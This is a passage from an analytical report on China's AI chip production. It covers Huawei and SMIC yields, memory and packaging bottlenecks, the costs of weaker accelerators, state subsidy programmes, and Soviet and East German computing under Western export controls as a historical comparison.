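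Money spent on new factories takes time to produce chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of chip factories spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025. SMIC's rival Hua Hong expects to process only several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If that means 4,000, the new line would add about a fifth to China's advanced wafer production, which TrendForce reported as fewer than 20,000 a month early in the year. Over a single year, the elasticity of working chip output with respect to factory spending is close to zero, even if the factories eventually succeed.

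The redesign row has the highest elasticity because the state pays for a design once and every later wafer benefits. But Huawei has already switched to smaller dies. It could shrink them again, but each reduction would gain less because fewer dies are lost to defects once yield is high.

Spending on engineers and inspection tools may also have a high return. A 10% cut in defect density raises the yield of 400 mm² dies by only 8% if the density starts at 0.2, but it raises the yield of 665 mm² dies by 39% if the density starts at 0.5. Improvements add more when the process is worse, which is a reason to expect fast early gains on N+3, provided that SMIC's engineers can find what causes the defects.

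All the rows about wafers assume that each good die gets the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs. Wccftech, citing the CSIS report, calculates that SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 would have allowed 400,000 910Cs a month at a 20% yield, or 4.8 million a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish only 1.5 million accelerators of all kinds in 2026. As long as HBM sets the limit, spending more on logic wafers adds no working chips (an elasticity of zero), and the useful spending is on memory, designs that need less of it, and packaging.

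### Packages that fail

A failed package wastes the good dies and HBM in it, and Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of Huawei's packages work.

A modest failure rate for each part is enough to produce that figure. A 910C has ten main parts: two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If the assembler attaches each one successfully 98% of the time, all ten attachments succeed in 82% of packages. With six parts, as in a 950DT, the share would be 89%, and with 16 it would be 72%. Huawei's plan to put more silicon in each package will therefore make packaging harder.

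A state can afford to lose dies and memory to packaging failures, but it may be unable to replace the memory. In the earlier example, 4 million HBM stacks were enough for 500,000 accelerators. At an 80% packaging yield, 400,000 of those accelerators work and the failures destroy 800,000 stacks. At 95%, 475,000 work, or 19% more from the same memory. Better packaging is one of the few improvements that raise output while HBM is scarce.

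*Chiplet Actuary* multiplies wafer, die, packaging and test yields to get the overall yield of an ordinary one-die chip. According to the paper, this method fails for packages with several dies because their production is more complex. At a 26% die yield, a wafer with 80 dies makes ten good pairs if the assembler tests the dies before pairing them, but only about three if it doesn't.

Huawei may face that problem when it starts stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding and plans for its Ascend line in 2030. On Epoch AI's figures, about half of two-die stacks would work with phone-sized dies at a 70% yield, compared with about 1% with 800 mm² dies at the same defect density.

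### The cost of running weaker chips

Weaker chips need more electricity, cabling and floor space in a data centre to do the same work. Nvidia's B300, two generations newer than the H100, can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. The Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion, so in theory it takes 6.75 of them to replace one B300. Two are enough to match the B300's memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can write its answers.

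The calculations below use the current price of the 950DT and Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for the B300. They also assume that each chip needs $5,000 of networking and 2 kilowatts of power, including cooling, and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 2-kilowatt figure is not based on a measured comparison of the two chips' power use.

| | One B300 | 6.75 Ascend 950DTs (same arithmetic speed) | Two Ascend 950DTs (same memory bandwidth) |
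|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $40,000 | $251,000 | $75,000 |
| Networking | $5,000 | $34,000 | $10,000 |
| Electricity for five years | $7,000 | $47,000 | $14,000 |
| Total | $52,000 | About $330,000 | About $100,000 |

A buyer of Huawei's chips pays between two and six times as much as a buyer who can get Nvidia's, depending on the workload. Chips account for about three-quarters of the bill, and electricity for about a seventh. At Epoch AI's older price of $20,000 per chip, Huawei's 950DT offered the same bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's chip. The HBM shortage has since roughly halved the 950DT's bandwidth per dollar.

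Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of Huawei's Kirin phone chip gives some idea of the efficiency gap. They found that at about 4.5 watts, an Apple core from 2020 does 57% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core. One of Apple's newer low-power cores does 20% more than Huawei's on a single watt. The cores differ in design and manufacturing process, and a phone core is a poor guide to an AI accelerator, but the direction of the gap is clear.

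MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* reports that the Chinese government already offers energy subsidies to data centres that use the less efficient domestic chips. On the assumptions above, all 1.5 million chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would use about $2.1 billion of electricity a year. Paying half of that would cost the government about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

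Whether many weak chips can replace fewer strong ones depends on how much the chips have to communicate. Patel and colleagues argued that a buyer offered an Nvidia chip with half the speed at half the price could buy twice as many. This works well for serving a model to many users, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Training is harder because thousands of chips work on one job and keep exchanging results.

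Suppose each step of a training run takes one second on Nvidia's chips, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.2 for communication, and a buyer replaces them with enough Huawei chips to do the arithmetic in the same 0.8 seconds. If communication takes three times as long, the step takes 1.4 seconds. To get back to one second, the buyer must halve the arithmetic time by doubling the number of chips, to 13.5 for each B300. This assumes the extra chips do not slow communication further. If communication takes five times as long, it takes a full second by itself, so adding chips cannot bring the step back to one second.

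Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them in one fast network. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 chips. They fill 128 racks of accelerators, at 64 chips per rack, and have the same theoretical arithmetic speed as 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. All the chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot offer this across thousands of chips, so data going to a distant part of the SuperPoD passes through shared links that may be congested. The network also needs more switches and optical modules, which use power and break down.

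Epoch AI thinks the design could suit large models that divide their parameters among many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip stores fewer parameters, and the messages between chips are tiny. But Huawei has not published measurements of how well its network handles heavy traffic.

Software could matter as much as hardware in determining how many weak chips it takes to match a strong one. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one serving program as with another. Some of China's cheapest extra compute may therefore come from programmers who make better use of the chips it already has. Huawei has published much of its software and committed tens of thousands of its chips to outside developers.

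Money can pay for the electricity, networks and programmers, but replacing good chips with weaker ones also takes more chips. MERICS notes that Huawei's reliance on large networks increases the number of chips it needs, while projected Chinese production is only a fraction of domestic demand. Matching the arithmetic speed of 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026.

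## What China's chip subsidies have bought so far

China has promised its chip industry far more money than it has visibly spent, and it has let some chipmakers fail, which suggests that its support has limits. But state money helped build the country's leading makers of logic chips (SMIC), DRAM (CXMT) and flash memory (YMTC), and covering the losses on advanced chips would take only a small part of the state's annual spending on industry.

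### What the Big Fund has promised and spent

The central government invests in chipmakers mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of the money. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the fund's three phases at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of about $98 billion.

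Those figures are capital that shareholders agreed to provide, and a fund may take years to collect and spend it. According to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, China has "invested" more than 686 billion yuan through the fund, but that is the total capital pledged for its three phases. The same page's timeline lists the second and third phases at 2 trillion and 3.4 trillion yuan, both ten times too high.

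Phase III has the largest gap between money promised and money paid. More than a year after its launch, it had reportedly raised only part of its 344 billion yuan because Beijing had become more careful about chip investments. DIGITIMES dates its first deal to September 2025, 16 months after the launch. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (August 2026) gave amounts for only two of the fund's investments, 450 million and 300 million yuan, which together equal 0.2% of the phase's capital. The fund has spent more than that, but outsiders cannot tell how much because it has not published the amounts of its other investments.

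The fund has also changed what it buys. Phase I put 60–70% of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce. Phase II still favoured factories, and its largest investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. Early reports about Phase III, such as Tom's Hardware's *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*, said it would concentrate on lithography and chip-design software. By August 2026 its managers had settled on advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips.

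This suits the shortages of 2026 better than another foundry would. The 450 million yuan went to Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for stacking and bonding HBM. The fund also bought 18% of a packaging company in Hefei and stakes in several designers of AI and networking chips. But Piotech Jianke had sales of only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025, so it is unlikely to equip much of CXMT's HBM production in the next year or two. The fund also invests outside the chip industry. In March 2026 DIGITIMES reported that it had backed a $362 million investment in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots.

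Because the Big Fund buys shares, it can get its money back. In June 2026 SMIC bought the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary SMNC that it did not already own, and paid the Big Fund and four other investors in new shares, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). The Big Fund received 357 million shares, which were worth about 40 billion yuan at the closing price on 12 November, or 29% of Phase I's total capital, though it cannot sell them until June 2027. Counting the whole Big Fund as a subsidy therefore overstates what the state has given away. The subsidy is the difference between the fund's terms and those a private investor would have demanded.

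### Guidance funds, loans and tax breaks

Local governments provide much of the rest through guidance funds, which combine public and private money to invest in industries the state favours. The table separates what each programme promised from what is known about its spending.

| Programme | Promised | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, Phases I and II | 343 billion yuan | Phase I is selling its holdings; Phase II is both buying and selling |
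| Big Fund, Phase III | 344 billion yuan | Mostly undisclosed |
| Guidance funds, all industries | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) | At least $500 billion |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | Undisclosed |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan | More than 25 deals, in several industries |
| Central bank funding for technology loans | 1.2 trillion yuan | A lending limit; borrowers must repay |

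The 7.7 trillion yuan total covers 2,178 funds and includes infrastructure projects. Wang puts the total without those projects at 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, but that category includes much more than chip companies.

Most of this money reaches companies through several layers. The national venture fund finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds that private managers usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private managers want their money back even sooner. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause that forces the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a date for its stock market listing. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally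 liable. These clauses come close to a hard budget constraint, so a young state-backed AI chip designer may still have to reduce its losses or close.

Cheap credit is harder to measure. The central bank lends to commercial banks at low rates if they lend to technology firms. It raised the limit on this programme from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion by early 2026, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a Rhodium Group report for the US Chamber of Commerce. The subsidy is only the interest that borrowers save. If the programme lowered their rates by 1.5 percentage points, for example, and the limit were fully used, borrowers across all industries would save 18 billion yuan a year.

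SMIC benefits from cheap credit. In the first half of 2026 it paid $179 million in finance costs on average debt of about $13.3 billion, or about 2.7% a year. A rate three percentage points higher would add about $400 million a year to those costs. Chinese interest rates are low for most borrowers, though, so not all of that saving comes from preferential treatment of chipmakers.

SMIC's tax bill for the same half-year was 9.5% of its pre-tax profit. At China's standard rate of 25%, the bill would have been $165 million higher. Some of the difference is unrelated to chip policy, because nearly a fifth of the profit was SMIC's share of gains at companies it partly owns. The power subsidies for data centres that use domestic chips help SMIC only indirectly, by making its customers' chips cheaper to run.

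### Results against the targets

China aimed to make 40% of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. But the market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied only about 16% of the country's chip market in 2020, and that Chinese-owned firms supplied only about 6%. TechInsights later estimated that factories in China supplied about 23% in 2023, so the country could not realistically reach 70% by 2025.

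China also still depends on imported chips. It exported more than 1 trillion yuan of chips in 2024 but imported twice as much. Exports have since jumped to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, which Ma reports as a rise of 111% on the year before. The jump is weak evidence of progress in Chinese firms' technology, because memory prices rose steeply over that period, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China whose exports count as Chinese.

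The 70% target is a poor guide to AI compute because a country could meet it with power-control chips and display drivers and still make no accelerators. Individual companies are a better guide.

CXMT was founded in Hefei in 2016 with the city's backing, and Phase II of the Big Fund owns 8.7% of it. According to MERICS, the company accounts for most of the rise in China's share of the DRAM market from 0.6% to 5% in four years. CXMT lost money every year until 2025, and a private owner might well have given up. But its backers knew from the start that catching up in memory would mean years of losses, so their support looks more like strategic purchasing than a series of rescues. CXMT's large profits in 2026 are due in large part to a worldwide memory shortage that its backers could not have planned for.

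Ho (2025) judges in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* that YMTC has reached the technological frontier in flash memory. The Big Fund's first two phases hold 23% of the company. YMTC's budget constraint was probably softer than CXMT's, because the state kept funding it after American export controls had wrecked its plans.

Fortune (2024) described the results of the Big Fund's first two phases as mixed, with successes including SMIC and YMTC but also several scandals. Since July 2022, corruption investigations have brought down senior figures at the fund, including its former general manager, Ding Wenwu.

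### Which failures the state allowed

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on a foundry for 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Its private founders had no chipmaking experience, but they won the support of a district government in Wuhan and hired a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive. HSMC obtained a DUV machine from ASML, then pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. By the end of 2019 the project had used about 15 billion yuan, by the district's count. In 2020 the money ran out and the district took over. It dismissed the staff the following year, before the factory had made any chips for sale.

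HSMC resembles the bad project in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, where a manager with no money of her own counts on a lender to keep paying. A soft budget let this hopeless project start, but the lender eventually stopped paying. Finishing the foundry would have cost more than 100 billion yuan, far more than a city district could afford, and nobody higher up thought the result would be worth that.

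The state treated Tsinghua Unigroup differently. Unigroup, a chip conglomerate majority-owned by Tsinghua University, borrowed heavily to buy companies and build memory factories. It defaulted on a bond in November 2020, with liabilities of about 200 billion yuan. A court put it through a bankruptcy reorganisation, and in 2022 a state-backed consortium took it over for 60 billion yuan. The old shareholders lost control, creditors had to accept new terms, and a court later convicted the former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, of corruption.

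YMTC kept operating and expanding throughout the bankruptcy of Unigroup, which had been its parent. By Kornai's survival test, Unigroup's owners and lenders faced a fairly hard budget constraint, while its most valuable factory faced a soft one. Forecasts of China's chip output should track the factories, because a bankruptcy that only changes their owners removes no machines and few engineers.

The state has also started to withdraw from some weaker firms. China Policy's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a summary of reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists five companies whose shares the fund was selling in early 2026. One of them, the chip designer Anlogic, lost 230–280 million yuan in 2025. The sales only weakly support Caixin's interpretation that companies would have to manage without state support. The fund was selling two or three percentage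 points at a time to other investors, and the fund's first phase is old enough that its backers expect their money back.

The failures of HSMC and Unigroup suggest that Beijing lets a chip company fail when the company has no working technology or when others can run its factories. Neither condition applies to SMIC's advanced lines, and no other Chinese foundry could replace them soon, so these failures are little reason to expect the state to abandon SMIC.

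### Whether subsidised production raises yield

The best argument for subsidising bad chips is that companies learn to make good ones by making them. Ho argues that Chinese policy encourages this learning by supporting buyers as well as makers. Subsidies for servers, phones and electric cars create demand for Chinese chips, the extra orders justify more production, and costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, though Ho gives no yield data.

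Older memory chips provide better evidence. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM that firms in several countries made between 1974 and 1992. They found that a firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its cumulative output doubled. Firms learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a rival made.

If the whole fall in cost came from better yield, a yield of 30% would rise to 37.5% after one doubling of cumulative output, 47% after two and 59% after three. Three doublings multiply cumulative output by eight. A factory with one year's production behind it would need seven more years to get there at constant annual output, but only a little over two if it doubled its output each year. A state that pays for unsold or unprofitable chips can therefore help a factory reach a good yield years sooner.

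SMIC's 7 nm yields have risen since 2023, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that subsidies make a chipmaker learn faster, because companies that are never rescued also improve their yields with experience. State support and Huawei's lack of any other foundry let SMIC produce enough defective chips to learn from. CXMT appears to be doing the same with HBM3E.

Irwin and Klenow also found that little experience carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. If that holds for logic chips, SMIC's experience at 7 nm will help less with N+3 and N+4 than a forecaster might assume from the first improvement.

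Guaranteed rescue could weaken companies' incentive to learn, because managers who expect the state to cover their losses have less reason to find the cause of each defect or drop a failing supplier. HSMC spent billions without making a single chip for sale, so it gained no production experience. According to Rhodium Group, companies that enter China's support system seldom leave it, especially those the central government owns. Auditors also found fraudulent subsidy claims in 2024, and local governments later recovered or reassigned about 6 billion yuan.

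Rhodium Group also found almost the opposite problem, that guidance-fund managers were too afraid of losses to support early technology. Because they faced short performance reviews and strict audits, they backed large, well-connected or mature companies instead. Managers with unlimited money would be unlikely to act this cautiously.

Competition can replace the threat of closure, because when local governments back rival firms, the weaker ones lose customers even if nobody shuts them down. Electric cars are the usual example. According to Wang, about 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors could compete anywhere. Advanced foundries have not faced this kind of competition. SMIC makes nearly all of China's 7 nm chips, and designers waiting for its capacity cannot take their orders elsewhere. Hua Hong's new line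 may change that, but for now Huawei and the government put most of the pressure on SMIC.

The learning argument is stronger for a company that has a working process, a demanding customer and growing orders. SMIC has all three, so forecasters should expect its yields to keep rising. They should give almost no weight to the money announced by a new local project that has none of them.

### Who pays for SMIC's advanced chips

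SMIC is profitable, though it is the national champion one would most expect to lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit of $953 million on record revenue of $3.19 billion, and its gross margin rose to 29.9% from 22.0% a year earlier. These figures come from 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Profit for SMIC's own shareholders more than doubled to $428 million.

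Part of SMIC's profit in 2026 came from investments. In the second quarter, shareholders' profit rose nearly 262% to $479 million (Global Times, *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%*, 2026). But $194 million of SMIC's income that quarter was its share of profits at other companies, including funds whose holdings had risen in value. In the third quarter, that share was a loss of $23 million. Operating profit is the better measure because it excludes these items, and it doubled over the year to $710 million.

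SMIC does not publish separate results for its advanced chips, so outsiders have to work out who pays for them. The possible payers are buyers of its mature chips, customers such as Huawei that have no other supplier, and the state.

Mature chips contribute to SMIC's revenue. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter. Demand for phone chips was weak, so the company moved the spare capacity to specialty memory and power-control chips, which sell for more. IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expected full-year revenue above $12 billion and a gross margin of about 26%. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that Chinese foundries in general can fill their factories, raise prices and profit from mature chips, but have not closed the gap in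 lithography or at the leading edge.

A rough calculation puts a limit on how much SMIC's mature business could be covering losses on advanced wafers. Suppose SMIC processes 20,000 advanced wafers a month and sells them for $10,000 each. They would make up under 5% of its wafers but bring in $600 million a quarter, or 19% of revenue. The rest of the business would bring in $2.59 billion. It would have to be earning a gross margin above 37% if the advanced wafers were losing any money, and 48% if they were losing $5,000 each.

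A margin of 37% is possible for mature chips in a boom, but 48% is hard to believe when SMIC's overall margin was 22% a year ago. At 45,000 advanced wafers a month, the rest of the business would need a 52% margin even if the advanced wafers broke even. SMIC may lose a little money on advanced chips, but its accounts are inconsistent with the ruinous losses that the cost argument assumes.

SMIC's profit split supports this. Its most advanced lines belong to SMSC, a Shanghai subsidiary in which the Big Fund and Shanghai's own chip funds hold large stakes. Outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries received $223 million, or 34% of the group's third-quarter profit, up from 30% in the first half, even though SMIC had just bought out the outside owners of SMNC. Heavy losses at SMSC would fall largely on the outside shareholders and pull their share down, but profits at other partly owned factories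 could be hiding a smaller loss.

Customers probably cover most of the cost of advanced production. China accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter, up from 86.2% a year earlier. Huawei cannot buy chips from TSMC, and it can pass SMIC's prices on because export controls have left its own buyers with few alternatives.

The state's direct payments look small by comparison. SMIC listed $20 million of government funding among its one-off gains in the first half of 2026. Regular grants may appear elsewhere in its accounts. But even if all $171 million of its other operating income came from the government, that would be only 3% of revenue, and SMIC would have made a profit without it.

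Patient capital matters more than grants. Depreciation, the yearly charge for machines and buildings SMIC has already bought, makes up about 42% of its production costs, and state funds provided much of the money for those purchases. Excluding one-off gains, SMIC earned about 4% a year on its shareholders' capital in the first half of 2026. A 10% return would have required about $1.3 billion more profit a year. State funds accept the lower return for strategic reasons, and private shareholders accept it too, presumably because they expect growth.

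SMIC can now pay for more of its own expansion. In the second and third quarters, its operations generated $3.7 billion in cash, and it spent $2.9 billion on equipment and buildings. It also invested $2.3 billion in companies it partly owns, but has not said which ones. If those companies are building advanced factories, SMIC's results would include only part of their start-up losses, and the calculation above would be too favourable.

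SMIC's good fortune may not last. According to Ma, Zhao said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Prices for mature chips could then fall, while depreciation, which rose about 30% in 2026, would continue. That would be the first real test of whether SMIC's budget is soft. Until then, a forecaster can expect SMIC to keep making advanced chips without assuming a rescue.

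### The limits of the state's money

China's public finances have weakened. Government revenue fell from 22% of GDP in 2014 to 15% in 2025, according to Henry Storey of the Lowy Institute. Rhodium Group compares this with an average of around 34% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that China's deficit reached 14.3% of GDP in 2025 on a broad measure that includes off-budget spending.

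Local governments are under the most strain. They used to get about 40% of their revenue from selling land, and that income has halved in five years. The number of new guidance funds fell by 32% in 2024, and the capital pledged to them fell by 37%. Average grants to listed companies also fell that year, for the first time since at least 2016. The central government owes only about 30% of GDP, but it backs local governments and state companies in an economy whose total debt outside the financial sector exceeds 300% of GDP.

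Chip subsidies also compete with many other programs for state money. In 2025 the finance ministry set aside about 300 billion yuan to help people replace old cars and appliances, and in 2024 makers of electric cars and batteries received $17.5 billion in subsidies. Rhodium Group describes China's current approach as an "industrial policy of everything" and expects the funding to be spread more thinly.

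So far, the budget squeeze has fallen on spending outside technology. Total government spending grew by about 1% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on science and technology grew by about 5%. The 2026 budget raises science and technology spending another 7.1%, to nearly 1.3 trillion yuan ($194 billion). Officials in Xi'an cut spending on courts, roads and schools but raised subsidies for technology. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in a short list of technologies that includes chips. Rhodium Group thinks that for at least five more years Beijing can keep funding industry at levels well beyond what most countries could afford.

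The sums needed for AI chips are small compared with these budgets. In the earlier example of a very poor yield and a wafer price of $30,000, covering Huawei's losses on a year's output cost $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the science and technology budget. New factories would cost much more. If $10 billion buys 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the government's target of 100,000 requires about $40 billion, or 267 billion yuan, slightly less than one year of subsidies for buyers of new cars and appliances. Beijing could afford this over several years if it were able to buy the chipmaking machines.

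Fiscal strain should therefore change which projects go ahead more than how many AI chips China makes. Local ventures like HSMC depend on the weakest budgets, and having fewer of them would free engineers and equipment for SMIC and CXMT. Funding cuts for data centres would be more serious. Developers proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024. More than 100 projects have been scrapped and, according to Wang, many centres have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity. Totals of H100-equivalents include idle chips, so they overstate how much compute is in use.

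Customers pay for most of the chips, so their budgets could also become a limit. Four Chinese companies have applications among the world's top 100 AI applications by recurring revenue. Together, those applications earn $447 million a year, about 1% of the list's total and enough to buy roughly 12,000 Ascend 950DTs. Large buyers such as ByteDance can pay for AI chips with money from their other businesses, but many smaller firms will need state money or outside investors.

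### Compared with American spending

Phase III of the Big Fund, the largest yet, is about the size of the $52.7 billion that the United States set aside for its chip industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022. But Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested more than $350 billion in 2025 alone, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. That is over three times the combined capital of all three phases of the Big Fund, which cover more than a decade.

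Nvidia will likely make 5.9 million chips in 2026. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, they would cost buyers $236 billion. The largest buyers are American companies, which expect to earn the money back and so need no subsidy to keep buying.

A large part of what an American company pays for an accelerator is Nvidia's profit, which adds nothing to the number of chips. China's Big Fund mostly buys shares in factories and toolmakers, which can keep producing for years. China could therefore get more chips per dollar than the spending totals suggest, if it had the machines and memory to make them.

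## Soviet and East German computing

The Soviet Union and East Germany paid for chipmaking under Western export controls for decades before China did. By the 1980s, East Germany was making chips that cost several times as much as foreign ones. Both countries could get computers for their most important projects, but most other users had too few.

### Zelenograd and the copying of American designs

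The Soviet chip programme centred on Zelenograd, a town outside Moscow. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC’s in the USSR* describes one of its plants, Angstrem, which opened in 1963 to develop new processes and pass them on to factories elsewhere in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Angstrem at first kept close to American firms, starting mass production of a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975, a year after Intel introduced one, and releasing a 16-kilobit chip in 1978, again a year behind.

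Soviet and East German computer makers copied whole American designs. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet planners based a new family of computers, Ryad, on IBM's 360 series. IBM had already mass-produced the 360 successfully, and the planners hoped to run its programs, then the largest collection in the world. The first Ryad models reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Most Soviet microprocessors, the chips that hold a computer's central processor, were probably modeled on American chips too, many of them Intel's. East Germany's first microprocessor, a copy of the Intel 8008, appeared in 1978, six years after the original, according to the reference article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*.

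An engineer who takes a foreign chip apart can trace its circuits but cannot see how the factory made it. The economist Joseph Berliner made this point in 1976, as Stokes notes in *Constructing Socialism* (2000), a study of East German technology. The CIA thought a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out a microprocessor's design, after which a factory still had to learn to make it.

The embargo targeted that manufacturing knowledge. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, and by 1971 these controls had kept the Soviet Union from buying the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits. But the embargo did not block every transfer of technology. By 1974 Poland had bought a complete production line for integrated circuits from France, and a Japanese company was soon to build a memory factory in Soviet Armenia.

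### What the CIA could and could not count

American intelligence analysts struggled to estimate Soviet chip yields, as outsiders now struggle to estimate SMIC's. The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (March 1974) estimated that in 1972 the Soviet Union made 45 million monolithic circuits, which are built on a single piece of silicon, and about 40 million simpler hybrid circuits, which combine separate parts. The analysts added up estimates for individual factories, but they had almost no information on yield and thought that probably only a fraction of the total was usable.

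The analysts reached their conclusion by comparing the supply of integrated circuits with demand. Known civilian products needed at most 8 million circuits, about a tenth of output, and few Soviet weapons seemed to use them at all. This gap is weak evidence of low yield, because the analysts knew little about military demand and factories may have been stockpiling. But other reports are consistent with low yield. To get one Ryad computer working, workers had to strip parts from three others on the production line. The CIA's production table also made no deduction for parts that customers rejected, which the agency believed were numerous.

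The CIA's March 1985 study started from a market research firm's estimate that companies in the non-Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. Its analysts suspected, from what they called "fragmentary information", that Soviet production was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000.

| Product | Soviet Union | West |
|---|---|---|
| Computers made in 1970 | About 800 | About 16,000 in the United States |
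| Minicomputers | Hoped to make 1,000 of the main series a year by 1982 | Nearly 100,000 of one DEC series installed by the end of 1981 |
| Microprocessors made in 1983 | 60,000 to 600,000 | Over 60 million |
| Largest scientific computers | 5–10 Elbrus machines a year from 1979 | Seven Cray supercomputers a year on average, 1976–84 |

The machines in the last row were not comparable, even though the two sides look equal there. A single-processor Elbrus had a rated speed of 1.5 million operations a second, which the CIA considered optimistic. Designers had planned for up to ten processors, but in 1982 a source knew of only one machine with even two. The CIA used the word "supercomputer" only for the planned Elbrus-2, which was meant to exceed 100 million operations a second but had not yet been produced. A count of large computers does not show this gap, just as a count of AI accelerators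 does not show the difference between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

The analysts nevertheless believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for "high-priority, low-volume" military and civilian projects. Everyone else, including its allies, would face shortages and delays. Even priority users could not always get the performance they wanted. Soviet disk drives were about ten years behind American ones, and the CIA was reasonably confident that the lack of fast computers had delayed, weakened or ruled out some military systems, with missile defence likely to suffer most.

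The analysts were estimating a rival's industry from limited evidence and could have erred in either direction, but one of their forecasts can be checked. They expected the Soviet Union to begin producing 256-kilobit memory chips only in the late 1980s. Angstrem's early memory chips had been a year behind Intel's, but CPU Shack reports that the plant had trouble with the 256-kilobit chip it began work on in 1985. Its yield was so low that it made only a few between 1986 and 1988, all marked as experimental, and it then decided to use dies from East Germany.

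Soviet engineers worked around poor yields in ways similar to Huawei's. Angstrem blocked off the faulty parts of memory chips and sold the chips with half or a quarter of their intended capacity. Intel did the same with some of its chips. Soviet designers also built many processors from several simple chips instead of a single complicated chip, and the CIA thought this was because Soviet factories had trouble making complicated chips. These processors were bulkier, more expensive and less reliable, but a factory with poor equipment could make them.

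### The Yerevan memory factory

In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought from a Japanese company a complete factory for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on thin wires. It cost about a dollar a bit, while most other kinds of memory cost pennies or less. Weapons designers liked it because it withstands radiation and keeps its contents when the power fails.

The Japanese company handed over the factory, in the Armenian capital Yerevan, in December 1976. The Soviet contract had demanded a rated output of 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan could make. At that rate, the factory should have produced 180 million bits in its first 18 months. According to the CIA, it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5% of the rated amount. Poor-quality Soviet base metals caused the shortfall, not the Japanese equipment.

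The Soviet state had paid for the factory, CoCom had failed to stop the sale, and the Japanese company had supplied enough documentation to build copies of the plant. But a second factory would have needed the same metals. This was a physical bottleneck in Kornai's sense, in a basic material rather than in the advanced machinery that embargoes usually target. An outsider who assumed the factory ran at its rated capacity would have overestimated its output more than twentyfold.

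New factories often start slowly, and the figures end after 18 months, so the metals may have improved later. By then, plated-wire memory was going out of use. The Japanese company stopped making it in the same year it handed over the factory.

### East Germany's late and expensive push

East Germany's leaders at first limited their spending on integrated circuits. The physicist Werner Hartmann started the country's research centre for the circuits in Dresden in October 1961, the year an American company first put them on sale. In September 1962 Erich Apel, a top economic official, ordered a minister to see that Hartmann's equipment orders were filled within two weeks. Hartmann later wrote that such decisions brought him no support in Dresden. At least 13 senior officials were responsible for the centre at some point between 1961 and 1963. Builders kept leaving for other sites because the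 centre was not on the list of priority projects, and the centre did not begin developing circuits until 1966.

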